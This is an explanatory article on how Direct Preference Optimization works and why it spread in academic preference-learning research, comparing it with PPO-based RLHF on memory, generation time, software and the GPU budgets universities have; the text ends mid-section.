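# Academic compute budgets and the rapid adoption of DPO in preference-learning research

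## What is preference training, and what did DPO change?

Preference training is a stage in making a chat model. Developers collect pairs of answers, mark the better answer in each pair, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the better ones. It is part of post-training, which covers all the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text from a large corpus. The best-known early method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a second model to score answers and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. In May 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a paper from a Stanford group, showed how to train on the pairs directly, with one classification-style loss, no separate scoring model and no text generation during training. University researchers quickly took up the method,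 known as DPO, and by 2024 DPO and its modifications were a main subject of open research on preference learning. A typical university project at the time had between one and eight GPUs, the processors that do the training. It is an open question whether DPO spread because it needs less compute, or whether data, software and the method's merit explain its rise better.

### Imitation and comparison

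After pretraining, a language model continues text in a likely way, and a likely continuation of a question is often not an answer. The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write example answers and the model trains to imitate them token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). To build InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that made RLHF famous, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with written answers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

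Writing good answers is slow, and people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they would struggle to write either. Researchers therefore collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank four to nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The labels are noisy, with two contractors agreeing on the same pair about 73% of the time.

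To learn from such data one needs a link between "how good is this answer" and "which answer will a person pick". Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap counts: add 100 to both rewards and the probability stays where it was. That looks like a minor nuisance, since it leaves the absolute level of a reward without meaning, but the whole of DPO hangs on it.

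### The RLHF pipeline

RLHF begins with an SFT model and a pile of preference pairs. Developers first build a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues took an SFT model, removed the final layer that picks the next token, and trained what remained to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

with y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. It shrinks as the chosen answer's lead grows. The resulting scores are useful and far from perfect: in a test with separate groups of contractors, reward models predicted the preferences of the people who had supplied their training data 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time.

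Then comes the reinforcement learning, a loop that runs many thousands of times:

1. Draw a prompt and have the policy (the language model in training) generate an answer. The prompts need no human labels; Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000.
2. Score the finished answer with the reward model.
3. Subtract a penalty for drift, which grows as the policy makes the answer more probable than the reference model does. The reference model is a frozen copy of the SFT model.
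4. Update the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), so that choices which led to a better result than expected become more probable.

The third step includes a penalty because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on. A policy that moves far enough from those answers will find text that scores well but reads badly. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) write in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* that the penalty also keeps the policy from settling too early on one kind of answer.

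The fourth step is difficult because the policy makes perhaps several hundred token choices but receives only one score, at the end, so PPO has to estimate which tokens deserve credit for it. It uses another network, the value model, to predict from a half-written answer how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the difference between what happened and what the value model predicted, and PPO raises or lowers the probability of each token accordingly. PPO also clips the update so that no single batch can change the policy drastically.

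That makes four models, whose division of labour *Foundations of Large Language Models* lays out in much the same way as Zheng and colleagues:

| Model | Job | Do its weights change during PPO? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Generates the answers; the product of the whole exercise | Yes |
| Value | Predicts the reward still to come, as a baseline for each token | Yes |
| Reward | Scores finished answers | No |
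| Reference | Supplies the probabilities from which drift is measured | No |

The policy, reference, reward and value models all take up memory during training, which *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the "Four-Model Bottleneck". The value model often starts as a copy of the reward model, and the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, as described between *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) and Ouyang and colleagues.

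The effort was worthwhile for OpenAI. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time when the two models were the same size.

### Open groups in May 2023

Few people outside the large companies could reproduce this. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to produce open replications when DPO appeared, and that most open models described as "aligned" had only been through SFT. Two papers from that summer support his account.

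*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford, identified three obstacles to preference-training research: human labels were too expensive, there was no trustworthy automatic evaluation, and there were no validated implementations to copy. The group addressed the first two by prompting commercial language models to stand in for human labelers, at about $6 per thousand judgments, and the third by publishing working code. In their test, PPO raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from LLaMA, Meta's openly released family, against OpenAI's Davinci003 from 44% to 55%, and it beat the other training methods they tried. Open PPO was therefore possible in May 2023, but it took a dedicated engineering project at a well-supplied university. Dubois and colleagues also mention that some people doubted whether reinforcement learning was worth the trouble, because Davinci003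 was the only model in OpenAI's instruct series that had used PPO, and its predecessor already worked very well without it.

Zheng and colleagues, at Fudan University and ByteDance, wrote in July that LLaMA and similar releases had quickly brought open models to the SFT stage. Most developers then tried to make their models helpful and harmless by adding suitable examples to the SFT data. Moving on to RLHF meant repeated failed runs and long searches for settings that kept training stable. "The stable training of RLHF has still been a puzzle," they concluded, and offered a modified PPO as a partial solution.

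### Four steps to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues kept the goal of RLHF but changed how to reach it. The derivation is short enough to follow in full.

Start with the penalised objective. RLHF seeks the policy π that maximises

E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over prompts and over answers drawn from the policy. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those answers, so it measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model π_ref. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. PPO tries to maximize this objective by trial and error.

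The objective also has an exact solution. Divide it by −β and collect the terms, and the task becomes to minimise the average of

log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) )

If the denominator were a proper probability distribution, this would be another KL divergence, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The denominator's values do not add up to 1, but one can divide them by their sum, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), taken over all possible answers. The best policy is then

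π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. For example, if the reference model gives each of two possible answers 50%, their rewards are 2 and 1, and β is 1, the optimal policy gives them 73% and 27%. Lowering β to 0.1 weakens the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and the higher-reward answer gets more than 99.9%.

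This formula was known before DPO and was of little direct use, because nobody can compute Z(x). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 possible answers of a hundred tokens. The next step is to turn the formula around and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The reward is the log-probability ratio between the optimal policy and the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt, log Z. In the example, the two log ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, and log Z is 1.62. Adding log Z to each ratio gives the original rewards of 2 and 1.

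Last, put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), and since only the gap between rewards counts, the term cancels. (0.38 minus −0.62 is 1, exactly the gap between the original rewards.) The one quantity that nobody could compute has dropped out. What remains is a probability of preference written entirely in terms of two language models, and one can fit it to the data in the ordinary way, with the model in training, π_θ, in the place of the unknown optimum. For a single pair the DPO loss is

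−log σ( β · log(π_θ(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − β · log(π_θ(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)) )

and training minimises its average over the dataset.

This loss is the same as the reward-model loss above, except that a log-probability ratio replaces the score. DPO is reward modelling in which the policy also serves as the reward model, hence the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that people often mistake DPO for a method that doesn't use a reward model.

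Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as β · log(π/π_ref) does not restrict which rewards the model can represent, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability above zero. Two reward functions that differ only by a prompt-dependent amount imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and each such family of functions has exactly one member of this form. The proof concerns the ideal solution, though. It assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and it does not guarantee that training on a finite set of pairs ends up where PPO would have.

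### What one update does

The gradient of the loss, the direction in which training moves the weights, has a plain reading. For each pair the update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and it multiplies the whole step by a weight:

σ( r̂(x, y_r) − r̂(x, y_c) ), where r̂(x, y) = β · log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The quantity r̂ is the policy's implicit reward. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every r̂ is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. If r̂ for the chosen answer rises to 3 above r̂ for the rejected one, the pair's weight falls to about 0.05. If it is 3 below, the weight is about 0.95, so training gives more weight to the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

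The weight on each pair matters. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, an older method without this weight that raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones. On summarisation the model broke down, and the samples they printed are mostly the word "when" repeated. A probability can be pushed down indefinitely, and in practice DPO's weight limits this by shrinking as the model learns to rank the pair correctly.

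The DPO loss takes about four lines of code. Computing it requires the log-probability of each answer under the policy and the reference model, which each model can calculate in a single pass over existing text.

### Fixed data, fresh data and LoRA

DPO in this form is offline training, because the dataset is fixed before the run begins. RLHF with PPO is online, because the policy generates new answers throughout training and the reward model scores them. Data is on-policy when the answers come from the model being trained. An offline dataset can start out on-policy, and in the DPO recipe researchers sample both answers in each pair from the reference model, which is where the policy starts. But Rafailov and colleagues expected people to prefer reusing public datasets, whose answers come from some other model. For that case they advise training first on the chosen answers alone, so that the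 answers in the dataset are at least plausible outputs of the reference model.

Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft developed LoRA, a method for training large models with less memory (*LoRA*, 2021). It freezes all the original weights and trains two narrow matrices added beside each large matrix it adapts. On GPT-3, this cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. LoRA is independent of DPO and works with SFT, DPO or PPO.

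### What the DPO paper tested

The experiments of Rafailov and colleagues cover three tasks, with models of at most 6 billion parameters.

The cleanest comparison used a toy problem. GPT-2 Large, which has under a billion parameters, had to continue the opening words of film reviews in a positive tone, and an existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Because the true reward was known, the researchers could plot how much reward each method gained for a given drift from the reference model. Across 22 runs with different settings, DPO gained more reward at every level of drift, even compared with a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier. This is striking because both methods pursue the same objective and this version of PPO had better information. The researchers had also tuned it and normalised its rewards, so a careless setup is not an obvious explanation.

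The DPO paper tested summarisation by training GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 served as the LLM judge (a language model that compares other models' answers) and compared each method's summaries with ones written by people. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (the setting for randomness in the output). PPO's win rate also fell much more as the temperature rose. On news articles, which neither model had seen in training, DPO won 36% of comparisons and PPO 26%.

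Four percentage points is a small margin, and changing the judge's instructions could move the result by more than that. GPT-4 preferred DPO summaries to PPO summaries 54% of the time when the prompt asked for concision as well as coverage, but only 47% of the time when it asked for coverage alone. The group used the first prompt for its main results because it produced judgments closer to those of human raters. The human raters preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time, which is the best evidence in the paper that DPO performed at least as well as PPO on a realistic task.

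The dialogue experiment lacked a working PPO model. The group trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's public collection of 170,000 conversations with preference labels. For comparison, they took a published PPO model that others had trained on the same data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than the base Pythia model. They instead generated 128 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, which they called "a rough proxy for PPO-level performance". DPO matched or beat this substitute, and was the only computationally efficient method whose answers GPT-4 preferred to the chosen answers in the dataset. The experiment is weak evidence of how DPO compares with PPO, but it suggests how hard it was to get a decent open PPO model in 2023.

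DPO reached these results with almost no tuning. β was 0.1, or 0.5 for summarisation, and the other settings stayed the same. For a group choosing a method in the summer of 2023, that may have mattered as much as the win rates. Rafailov and colleagues claimed parity or better only for the model sizes they had tried. They left open how DPO would behave on models orders of magnitude larger and whether it would generalise as well as training against an explicit reward model.

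## Why did DPO fit university hardware when PPO was hard to run?

DPO holds two models in memory where PPO holds four, and it generates no text during training. A company with a thousand GPUs can run either method, and a student with one gaming card can run neither without shortcuts. Most university researchers have hardware between these extremes, where DPO can be practical even when PPO is not.

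### What university researchers have

In the most relevant survey, which is also the smallest, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (*$100K or 100 Days*, 2024) asked academic AI researchers in April 2024 what hardware they could use for a single project. Fifty people at 35 institutions answered, about 60% of them PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, while better-equipped ones could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. The paper puts the usual range at one to eight GPUs. Renting more was rarely possible because 85% had no cloud budget. In addition, 41% had clusters that could not spread a job over several machines, so each job was limited to the GPUs in one machine.

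The most popular cards were the RTX 3090 (a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, about $1,300), the A6000 (48 GB, $4,800) and the A100 (80 GB, $19,000). Only 10% of respondents could use the newer H100. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, so the sample is neither large nor random, and people short of GPUs may have been more likely to answer.

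In July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Lee, Puerto and colleagues surveyed members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for language-processing research, and got 312 responses. They published the results in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023). Of the 229 people who gave a number of GPUs, 62% had fewer than eight. In the previous year, 57% of respondents had been unable to run an experiment that mattered to one of their projects. About a quarter of the sample worked in industry, and the group found no statistically significant gap in GPUs between industry and academia. However, 15 respondents had about 86% of all the GPUs in the survey. Small compute budgets were therefore normal across the field, not only at universities.

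Two other groups counted the GPUs that published papers mention. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, collected 5,889 papers on large pretrained models accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median reported count was four GPUs, and a few giant projects raised the mean to 46. Only about 16.5% of the papers give a number, and those numbers tend to be low. For 140 papers, the group compared the published count with what the first author told them, and found that 46% had used more GPUs than the paper reported and 15% had used fewer. The group used a language model to extract the counts, and it found one in 116 of 312 test papers, while human readers found one in 172.

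In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from the three main language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 38.5% name both the type and the number of GPUs, so the exact hardware behind most of the papers is unknown. Among the 2025 papers that give a count, 35.9% used one or two GPUs, down from 49.5% in 2020, and 11.7% used nine or more. The median hardware reported in 2025 had a peak speed of 1,248 trillion operations per second, equal to that of four A100s. Chen and colleagues recorded each paper's largest configuration but not how long it ran, and their sample, like Hao's, includes industry papers.

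A poll of academics and two counts of published papers all give a figure of about four GPUs. None of these studies is conclusive alone, but they agree despite having different flaws, so four is a reasonable number to plan with.

Researchers may have to wait for GPUs even when their university owns them. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024), a report on a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, describes labs with a few workstations or a small cluster of their own, and campus clusters with a few hundred GPUs that many departments share through a queue. One of Khandelwal's respondents waited up to two or three days for a slot. Waits get longer before conference deadlines, when everyone wants the GPUs at once, so labs value having a machine of their own that is always free. Campus clusters are also falling behind industrial ones.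 *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that university systems grow by about 18% a year and industrial systems by about 78%. A training method that can finish on a lab's own machine avoids the queue, an advantage that GPU-hours don't measure.

### Memory for a model with 7 billion parameters

These memory figures are calculated rather than measured, and assume full fine-tuning (training every weight) of a 7-billion-parameter model with Adam, the standard optimizer. In the usual setup, each trained parameter needs 16 bytes of GPU memory: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for Adam's two running averages. A frozen parameter needs only the 2 bytes for its weight. A model being trained therefore needs 112 GB and a frozen one 14 GB.

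| | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (trained) | 112 GB | 112 GB |
| Value model (trained) | none | 112 GB |
| Reference model (frozen) | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Reward model (frozen) | none | 14 GB |
| Total | 126 GB | 252 GB |

Both totals leave out activations, which are the intermediate results that training stores for each batch. PPO's total also leaves out the working memory for generating text. Both methods therefore need more memory than these totals, by an amount that depends on the batch size and the length of the answers.

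PPO needs exactly twice as much as DPO. Whether this difference matters depends on the GPUs, as the next table shows. The table assumes that software splits the load evenly across all GPUs in one machine. Each price is the sum of the GPU and system prices that Khandelwal and colleagues give.

| Machine | GPU memory | Approximate price | Holds DPO's 126 GB? | Holds PPO's 252 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
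| 4 × RTX 3090 | 96 GB | $13,000 | No | No |
| 2 × A100 | 160 GB | $40,000 | Yes | No |
| 8 × RTX 3090 | 192 GB | $21,000 | Yes | No |
| 4 × A6000 | 192 GB | $27,000 | Yes | No |
| 4 × A100 | 320 GB | $84,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 × A6000 | 384 GB | $49,000 | Yes | Yes |

Four A100s have enough memory for both full PPO and DPO, four A6000s have enough only for DPO, and four RTX 3090s have enough for neither. Memory therefore gives DPO an advantage only on a middle range of ordinary university machines.

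PPO can also need less than twice as much memory as DPO. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficient RLHF*, a Microsoft paper on PPO's memory use, that the reward model may be smaller than the policy. With reward and value models of 1 billion parameters each, PPO would need 112 + 14 + 16 + 2 = 144 GB, only 14% more than DPO. One can also move Adam's 12 bytes per parameter (the precise copy and the two averages) to the computer's ordinary memory, though this slows training. If all the models have 7 billion parameters, this frees 84 GB of GPU memory for each trained model, leaving 42 GB for DPO and 84 GB for PPO. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), who present an open-source training package in *OpenRLHF*, say it can run PPO with a 7-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090 gaming cards, which have 96 GB in all. They give no speed for this setup, and their benchmarks for that model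 size use 16 data-centre GPUs.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may matter more than the one with PPO. SFT of the same model takes 112 GB of memory, and DPO needs an eighth more. University groups were already running SFT, so nearly any lab that could fine-tune a model could run DPO on it right away, while PPO required a different class of machine.

### LoRA shrinks both methods

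If LoRA adds 40 million trained parameters to the 7 billion frozen ones, a typical number for a model this size, the added parameters take 40 million × 16 bytes = 0.64 GB. The frozen parameters take 14 GB, so the memory for a trained model drops from 112 GB to 14.64 GB.

DPO with a separate copy of the reference model now needs about 29 GB, and PPO with four separate models needs about 57 GB. PPO still takes about twice as much memory, but both fit on a single A100. Santacroce and colleagues measured PPO with LoRA on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, using one 80 GB card and one answer per batch. The models took 53 GB, and the whole run took 68 GB.

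LoRA also removes the need to store a separate reference model. The policy and the reference model have the same frozen weights and differ only in the added ones, so switching off the added weights turns the policy back into the reference model. DPO then needs one copy of the frozen weights, or about 15 GB, which fits on a $1,300 gaming card with some room for activations. PPO can share weights between the reward and value models too, because the value model usually starts as a copy of the reward model. This reduces its total to about 29 GB. Santacroce and colleagues reduced it further by training a single base model both to write answers and to score them, then attaching one set of LoRA weights for the policy and another for the value model. The models in this version, which they call Hydra-PPO, took up 16 GB.

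| Setup for 7 billion parameters | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 126 GB | 252 GB |
| LoRA, separate copy of every model | 29 GB | 57 GB |
| LoRA, one copy where two models share frozen weights | 15 GB | 29 GB |
| LoRA, one base model for everything | 15 GB | 15 GB |

By September 2023, researchers could run PPO in about as much memory as DPO needed. If memory had been the only obstacle, PPO should have become easy for universities to run that autumn.

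The results were modest, though. When GPT-4 compared the answers of five methods on four datasets, Hydra-PPO had an average win rate of 55.5%, against 50.7% for ordinary PPO with LoRA and 48.6% for plain SFT. With a smaller model of 1.3 billion parameters, Hydra-PPO fell behind ordinary PPO with LoRA, perhaps because a small model has trouble doing both jobs at once. Even at Microsoft, the group never ran full PPO, "due to its extreme cost". Their figure of 220 GB for it is an estimate, scaled up from smaller runs. It includes 112 GB for the models, less than half of the 252 GB above, so the group presumably assumed a different way of storing the optimizer's data, and the estimate can't be used to check that sum.

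### Storing the reference model's answers in advance

The DPO loss uses only two numbers per pair from the reference model, the log-probabilities of the two answers. These don't change during training, so a lab can compute them beforehand, save them to disk, and remove the reference model from memory. The file for 60,000 pairs holds 120,000 numbers and takes up about half a megabyte.

In the full fine-tuning example this saves 14 GB of 126, or 11%. Lambert gives a much larger figure in his lecture, a "~50%" cut in peak memory. Both can be right, because the saving depends on what else is in memory. The reference model makes up half of the total only when the policy needs about as much memory as a frozen model. That happens with LoRA and two separate copies, where memory falls from 29 GB to 15 GB. When all weights are trained and Adam's data is kept in ordinary memory, the saving is a third,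 from 42 GB to 28 GB. If the LoRA software gets the reference model by switching off the added weights, there is no second copy to remove, so storing the numbers saves only time.

DPO's stored reference log-probabilities remain valid when a researcher changes β or the learning rate, so a group that tries ten settings runs the reference model once. In PPO, the policy generates new answers during training, so the reference model has to stay available for the whole run.

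### Generation takes most of PPO's time

PPO needs at most twice as much memory as DPO, and clever engineering can remove even that difference. GRPO, an online algorithm that compares several answers to one prompt, also shows that memory doesn't fully explain DPO's advantage. It has no value model, so in the example it needs 112 + 14 + 14 = 140 GB, only 11% more than DPO, but it is still much slower because it has to generate answers during training.

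A model can compute the probability of an existing 300-token answer in one pass, but generating an answer of that length takes about 300 passes in sequence, because each token depends on the ones before it. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies this sequential generation as the main wall-clock bottleneck in online methods such as PPO and GRPO. More GPUs can generate more answers in parallel, but the tokens within each answer must still be generated one after another.

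Counting calculations does not show why PPO was hard to run. *ReaL* (2024) lists six operations in one round of PPO: the policy generates an answer; the reward, value and reference models each score it; then the policy and the value model each take a training step. As a rule of thumb, a pass over existing text takes 2 calculations per parameter per token, generation takes the same, and a training step takes 6. PPO therefore needs 2 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 6 = 20 calculations per parameter for each token of an answer, and DPO needs 2 + 6 = 8. By this count, generation is a tenth of PPO's work.

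Generating answers takes more than half of PPO's running time. *RLHFSpec* (2025) puts generation at more than 68% of the total, and Hu and colleagues found 80% when they profiled PPO with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 on A100s. For each token, the GPU has to fetch all 14 GB of weights from its memory, and it spends most of that time waiting. *OPPO* (2025) measured three types of GPU during generation and found that each used less than 40% of its capacity. Answers also differ in length, so fewer remain in the batch while the longest ones finish.

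*A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of why RLHF makes answers longer, documents a PPO run on the kind of machine a university has. It used LoRA and 8-bit weights (one byte each instead of two) on two GPUs. Two hundred steps took about 16 hours, or 32 GPU-hours per model. The researchers limited answers to 156 tokens on two of their three datasets, and warn that this limit strongly affects the speed.

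Converting these measurements to GPU-hours per thousand generated answers makes them comparable. The conversion doesn't adjust for differences in GPUs or answer lengths, so only the rough size of the numbers is meaningful.

| PPO run | Setup | GPU-hours per 1,000 answers | Share of time on generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santacroce and colleagues, PPO with LoRA | 7 billion parameters, A100, one answer per batch | 5.2 | 92%, including scoring |
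| Santacroce and colleagues, Hydra-PPO | The same, four answers per batch | 1.8 | 75%, including scoring |
| *A Long Way to Go* | LoRA, 8-bit weights, 2 GPUs, short answers | 2.5 | Not given |
| Hu and colleagues, DeepSpeed-Chat | 7 billion parameters, 16 A800s | 3.7 | 69% |
| Hu and colleagues, OpenRLHF | The same | 2.0 | 56% |

The difference between the two rows from Santacroce and colleagues shows how memory affects speed. A GPU that fetches the model's weights to write one token for one answer can write a token for each of four answers in nearly the same time, if it has enough memory. Hydra-PPO freed that memory and cut the time per answer by 65%. Hu and colleagues likewise criticize packages that keep all four models on the same GPUs, because they leave too little memory for a large batch and generation becomes slow. PPO's extra models therefore slow generation as well as take up memory,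 and the effect is greatest on small machines.

The stage timings that Hu and colleagues recorded for DeepSpeed-Chat, Microsoft's RLHF package, allow a rough estimate of how long DPO would take on the same hardware. For 1,024 answers on 16 GPUs, PPO took 855 seconds, including 126 for training the policy and the value model and 74 for scoring. DPO trains one model instead of two and makes one scoring pass instead of three, so it would take about 63 + 25 = 88 seconds. That is about a tenth of the PPO time with DeepSpeed-Chat and just under a fifth of the 471 seconds that PPO took with OpenRLHF. The estimate assumes that the policy and the value model take the same time to train and that the answers are equally long.

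Total GPU time depends on how much data each method processes. Hu and colleagues used 80,000 prompts for PPO, which would take about 164 GPU-hours at their best speed, or 41 hours on four GPUs if the speed per GPU holds. By the estimate above, one DPO run over 60,000 pairs (120,000 answers) would take about 45 GPU-hours, or 11 hours on four GPUs. PPO also needs a reward model, which takes a separate training run similar to a DPO run. A group with four GPUs for several days could run either method once.

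### Software

DPO runs in the same program as SFT, with a different loss and a second set of probabilities from a reference model. PPO has to coordinate the six operations that *ReaL* lists, which run best in different kinds of software. Generation, for example, runs best in software built for serving models to users rather than for training them.

Hu and colleagues' package combines three such tools. DeepSpeed trains the models and splits them over GPUs, vLLM generates the answers, and Ray controls where each model runs. After each update, the package copies the new weights from DeepSpeed to vLLM. The sample command for a 70-billion-parameter model sets 21 options, nine of which only distribute the models and the generation work among the GPUs.

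Good software made PPO much faster. In the 7-billion-parameter benchmark, OpenRLHF was 1.8 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat, even though Hu and colleagues had carefully tuned DeepSpeed-Chat and fixed bugs to get its fast generation mode working with LLaMA 2. By their account, TRL, a popular open library for preference training, had no separate generation engine for PPO at that time and saved memory by merging the policy with the value model. These are a developer's claims about rival products, but the repairs were concrete. OpenRLHF's paper appeared in May 2024, a year after DPO, so a student who wanted to run PPO in the summer of 2023 had to choose among slower and less finished packages.

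Someone also has to install and maintain all this. Gil and Jha report that graduate students often run their lab's cluster themselves, replacing failed machines and upgrading libraries, while researchers in industry have staff for it. No survey measures how many weeks a student loses to installing PPO, but the work takes time from the person who is supposed to write the paper.

### Failed runs

PPO needs more settings than DPO and fails more easily when they are wrong. Hu and colleagues list 11 measures that keep their version stable. These include using different learning rates for the policy and the value model (the value model's was 18 times as high in their runs), starting the value model from the reward model's weights, freezing the policy while the value model warms up, and rescaling the rewards. Each measure is simple once known, but if one is left out, the run may fail without any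 sign of which one is missing.

Experienced people had trouble with PPO too. Santacroce and colleagues describe it as "highly inconsistent". On a dataset from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer websites, their models learned to repeat their own answers, and several attempts to stop this failed for two of the three PPO versions. GPT-4 ranked ordinary PPO with LoRA below plain SFT on that dataset. *A Long Way to Go* reports a similar problem on its Stack data, where outputs tended to grow without limit after PPO.

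The number of runs a typical group threw away is unknown because papers report the runs that worked. Hao and colleagues remark that authors rarely acknowledge the cost of failed experiments. Consistent with this, they found that 46% of authors had used more GPUs than they reported, and some of those authors said the extra GPUs went to experiments left out of the paper. However, this finding covers all kinds of research on large models and doesn't isolate PPO.

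Failures matter so much on four GPUs because repeated runs can take weeks. Suppose a group tries three learning rates with each of three strengths of the drift penalty. With the figures above, the nine DPO runs take about 410 GPU-hours, or a little over four days. Nine PPO runs take about 1,470 GPU-hours, or 15 days, not counting the reward model. Only the DPO runs fit the "days at a time" of the typical respondent in Khandelwal's survey, and a group that needed a second round of PPO tuning would miss its deadline.

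The best explanation for why DPO fit university hardware is probably that PPO took more attempts to get right than a small machine could run. The two-GPU runs show that PPO itself was possible on such a machine.

DPO also needed tuning. Lambert recalls that it took until about autumn 2023 for people to find the data and settings that made it work well. But each attempt took a fraction of the resources that PPO needed, and PPO was not clearly better. When Hu and colleagues compared each method with the SFT model on 160 prompts, PPO won 63.5% of the time and DPO 60.1%, with a standard error of 3.8 points on each figure. Those results would give a student little reason to choose the slower method.

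### Costs that DPO moves elsewhere

DPO's low compute requirement applies only to the last stage of training, because DPO starts from an SFT model. PPO needs an SFT model too, so this does not put DPO at a disadvantage, but a group that trains its own must budget for SFT plus a little more for DPO. Many groups download a finished SFT model instead.

The larger saving comes from the answers, which a DPO dataset already contains. Somebody else paid to generate them, often with much bigger models than a university could run. According to Lambert, most modern DPO training uses preferences labelled by a strong language model, and UltraFeedback, from 2023, was the first prominent open dataset of this kind. Researchers can download it for free, although producing it took many GPU-hours and many paid requests to a commercial model.

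Buying labels directly is inexpensive compared with hardware. At the price of about $6 per thousand judgments that Dubois and colleagues reported in 2023, labels for 60,000 pairs would cost about $360, less than a third of the price of one RTX 3090. That excludes the cost of writing the answers, and a stronger judge or longer instructions would cost more. PPO also needs labelled pairs, to train its reward model, so DPO's advantage is that it needs no further text once the pairs exist.

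Groups that want on-policy data have to generate the answers themselves, which brings back the computation that DPO removed from the training loop. But it is less demanding than generating answers during training, because the group can generate them all beforehand on whatever GPUs are free that week. Only one model has to be in memory, which leaves room for large batches. The group can then reuse the same pairs for every later run, including runs that fail.

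## How did DPO spread after May 2023?

No DPO model attracted much notice for about five months after the method was published in May 2023. Zephyr then drew attention in October, as did Tülu 2 in November, and other groups quickly followed. DPO's low compute requirements can't explain this timing by themselves, because they were the same in June as in November. Other possible factors are code, base models, data and training settings.

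### The five-month wait

A lack of code explains little of the delay. Rafailov and colleagues released the few lines needed for the loss, along with a reference implementation that runs SFT and then DPO on language models in the format of Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models. Hugging Face's library, TRL, also gained a DPO trainer. The *TRL documentation* credits the trainer to Kashif Rasul, who also worked on Zephyr.

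The models in the DPO paper were already dated, and better base models came out that summer and autumn. Meta released Llama 2 in July, with models of up to 70 billion parameters, and Mistral AI released Mistral 7B in the autumn. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) rated Mistral 7B the best base model of its size and equal to a 34-billion-parameter LLaMA on many language tasks.

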